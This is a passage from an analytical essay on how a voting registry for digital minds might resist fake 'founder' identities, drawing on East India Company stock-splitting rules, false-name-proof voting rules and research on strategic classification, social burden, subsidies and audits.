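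In 1767 Parliament required stockholders to own their stock for six months before they could vote. This made splitting stock among friends riskier, because the friends legally owned it for half a year and might refuse to return it. The rule didn't limit how many friends could wait out the six months at the same time. A complaint from the period accuses the directors of bringing in large numbers of temporary stockholders six months before each election, at the risk of their own fortunes, and taking the stock back after the vote.

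The Regulating Act of 1773 doubled the waiting period to a year and raised the minimum for a vote to £1,000. It also gave larger holders more votes: two for £3,000, three for £6,000 and four for £10,000. Bowen notes that the Bank of England and the South Sea Company used similar scales.

| Votes from £10,000 of stock | Kept together | Split as far as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1773 | 1 | 20 |
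| After 1773 | 4 | 10 |

Before the Act, a £10,000 holder could get 20 times as many votes by splitting the holding, compared with only two and a half times as many afterwards. The new scale was close to the square-root rule described earlier. Parliament reduced the reward for splitting partly by giving more votes to the rich, who were best placed to split their holdings.

There were 2,826 stock accounts in March 1773, according to Bowen. The reform took the vote from small investors who held at least £500 but less than £1,000 of stock, even if they had owned it for decades and never lent it to anyone.

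The higher minimum also worked better for stock than it would for minds. After 1773, a holder with £10,000 could divide it among at most ten voters, because splitting stock doesn't create more of it. A maker can keep creating minds until it runs out of money or hardware. A bond would restore the limit, since each founder would need its own deposit. But the vote would then depend on property, as it did for the county freeholders, and most democracies have spent two centuries removing such requirements.

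### Voting rules for costly false identities

A society could change how it counts votes so that extra votes are never worth buying, instead of trying to make false founders unprofitable. Wagman and Conitzer found that a voting rule can respond to majorities if extra identities cost something.

In their model, voters choose between two options. Each voter values a win for their preferred option at 1 and a loss at 0, has one free vote, and pays c for every extra one. The best rule that gives nobody a reason to buy extra votes, treats both options alike and never punishes anyone for voting works as follows. If everyone agrees, their option wins. Otherwise, the option that is ahead wins with probability

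½ + c × (its lead in votes),

up to a maximum of 1.

An extra vote costs c and raises an option's chance of winning by at most c. Since a win is worth 1, the extra vote is never worth more than it costs. If c is 0.15, an option that leads by one vote wins 65 per cent of the time, an option that leads by two wins 80 per cent of the time, and an option that leads by four always wins. If c is at least 0.5, the rule is the same as an ordinary majority vote.

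If each voter independently prefers one option or the other with a fixed probability, very close results become rarer as the number of voters grows, so the chance that the rule selects the option most voters prefer approaches 100 per cent. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) extended the analysis to arbitrary costs.

Falling training costs are a problem here too. When the large lineage values control at $200 million and a false founder costs $5.6 million, c is 0.028, and a lead of 18 votes guarantees a win. After the tenfold fall in cost, c is 0.0028, and the necessary lead is 179 votes, more than the whole electorate of 100. A side that won by 60 votes to 40 would have only a 56 per cent chance of getting its way. If it lost the lottery, officials would have to explain to its 60 voters that this was possible only because computing had become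 cheaper.

The rule also assumes that the person who buys an extra vote pays for it alone. Wagman and Conitzer give an example in which c is 0.15 and two voters support each option. If both voters on one side buy an extra vote, their chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Each pays 0.15 and gains 0.3, because each also benefits from the other's purchase.

They also found the best rule that prevents groups from doing this. The chance that the leading option wins rises by c/k for each extra vote, where k starts at the smaller side's total and increases by one each time. With c still at 0.15, a side that is ahead by 60 to 40 has a chance of

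½ + 0.15 × (1/40 + 1/41 + … + 1/59) ≈ 56 per cent.

It would have been certain to win under the rule for individuals. The problem persists in large electorates. If c is 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring a given option, the majority loses at least 40 per cent of the time as the electorate grows.

The pessimistic result is probably the one that applies to digital minds, because a lineage whose 1,000 instances agree about politics can split the cost of a false founder among them. A political party can do the same among its members.

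### What a stricter test costs honest newcomers

Fees, bonds and delays burden every newcomer, honest or not. Computer scientists study the same problem as strategic classification, where subjects know how a test works and can change themselves to pass it.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so a school might want to count an applicant's books. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. The paper models the problem as a game in which a player called Jury publishes a test, and a player called Contestant sees it and decides whether to spend resources to look better. Jury wants to judge Contestant as it was before any change.

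Keeping the test secret doesn't reliably help, they argue, because details leak and outsiders can work out the rest from who passes. Jury can do better by expecting Contestant to cheat. If a good applicant has at least 100 books and nobody would pay for more than 40 extra, the school can ask for 140. Parents with fewer than 100 books will then give up, but those with exactly 100 will have to buy 40 they don't need.

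These costs depend on the value of what Contestant has before and after the change. For such costs, Hardt and colleagues describe an efficient way to find a test that is almost as accurate as possible. For more complicated costs, finding such a test can be NP-hard.

A voting registry could apply the same idea by scoring applicants from 0 to 100 on their evidence of independence, such as training records and outside audits. For example, an honest newcomer might start with 50 points and a false founder with 20. Both could buy more evidence at $20,000 a point, and a vote would be worth $1 million to each.

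If the registry requires 50 points, honest newcomers pass for free, but a false founder can pass by spending $600,000. Requiring 71 points raises the false founder's cost to $1.02 million, which deters it, but an honest newcomer then has to spend $420,000 to prove that its lineage really is new.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this kind of cost the social burden, the average amount that people who deserve to pass must spend to do so. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, any test more accurate than the best test that ignores cheating also has a higher social burden. The most accurate test has the highest burden of the options worth considering, so they suggest that institutions should often choose a test between these two.

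The burden is worse if honest newcomers are poor. Suppose evidence still costs a rich lineage $20,000 a point but costs an honest newcomer $60,000, perhaps because the newcomer has to pay strangers to reconstruct lost records. Suppose also that the newcomer can raise only $300,000.

| Points required | Cost to a false founder | Cost to an honest newcomer | Who registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $600,000 | Nothing | Both |
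| 55 | $700,000 | $300,000 | Both |
| 60 | $800,000 | $600,000 | Only the false founder |
| 71 | $1,020,000 | $1,260,000 | Neither |

No requirement both admits honest newcomers and keeps out false founders. At 60 points, the registry admits false founders and keeps out honest newcomers.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, found that a milder form of this occurs in general. When one group can change its appearance more easily than another, the test that suits the institution best wrongly admits some of the first group and wrongly rejects some of the second. Milli and colleagues show that the gap between the groups' burdens also grows as the test gets stricter. If two groups of deserving applicants are alike except that one pays three times as much as the other, the gap is always twice the smaller burden. At 60 points, a rich honest newcomer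 would pay $200,000 and a poor one $600,000. At 71 points, the amounts would be $420,000 and $1.26 million.

Milli and her co-authors also examined about 300,000 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. A lender that raised its minimum score to guard against manipulation would therefore burden reliable Black borrowers more than reliable white ones. A registry might similarly find that, among honest digital minds, those from small or defunct makers have the worst records.

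### Subsidies and audits

Helping poor applicants with their costs, the obvious remedy, can leave them worse off. Hu and colleagues found cases in which a subsidy for the disadvantaged group harmed both groups and benefited only the institution, which can respond to the subsidy by making its test stricter.

*To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) reports more encouraging results for subsidies that help people make real improvements instead of faking them. When the subsidy covered the whole cost, faking disappeared. Partial subsidies could widen the gap between groups, because only people whose costs were already low could afford the rest. In a registry, a rich lineage could also exploit the subsidy by leaving its false founders with no money of their own, so that the state would pay for their evidence.

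Audits may be a better use of the money because, unlike a stricter test, they can mainly burden cheats. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) adds the risk of detection to the cost of cheating, and counts the harm to honest people whom auditors wrongly accuse.

In the example where everyone pays $20,000 a point, a false founder gains $400,000 if the registry requires 50 points. If audits catch 30 per cent of false founders, a total penalty of $1.33 million, including the lost vote, would cancel that gain on average. If the audits also wrongly accuse 1 per cent of honest newcomers, honest newcomers lose an average of about $13,000 each, far less than the $420,000 each would spend to go from 50 points to 71.

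That advantage disappears if audits can't tell false founders from honest newcomers. If audits catch only 1 per cent of false founders, the penalty has to be $40 million. If they still wrongly accuse 1 per cent of honest newcomers, each newcomer loses $400,000 on average, and those accused lose the full $40 million. Audits are likely to have this problem with minds retrained from scratch, which have genuine training records and no copied weights.

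According to *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026), tests designed to resist gaming can wrongly reject people, and nobody has adequately solved this problem. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that a test designed to treat groups equally can become less fair than an ordinary one once people start to game it.

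The sharp boundary is part of the problem. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) argues that any fixed threshold is unfair to individuals when people can adapt to it, since two very similar applicants can get opposite results. A registry could give applicants near the boundary a chance of a vote instead of a firm decision. But a cheat who can make minds cheaply would then submit many near the boundary and keep the ones that received votes.

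A more promising approach is to choose requirements that a new mind would find hard to meet without becoming more independent of its maker. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) studies the same problem in general, asking how an institution that expects gaming can steer people towards real improvement. Officials could require the new mind to spend its waiting period running at an ordinary speed, earning its own living and mixing with minds outside its lineage. A maker could still hope that its 99 minds would stay loyal, but it would have to let them hear opposing views before they could vote.
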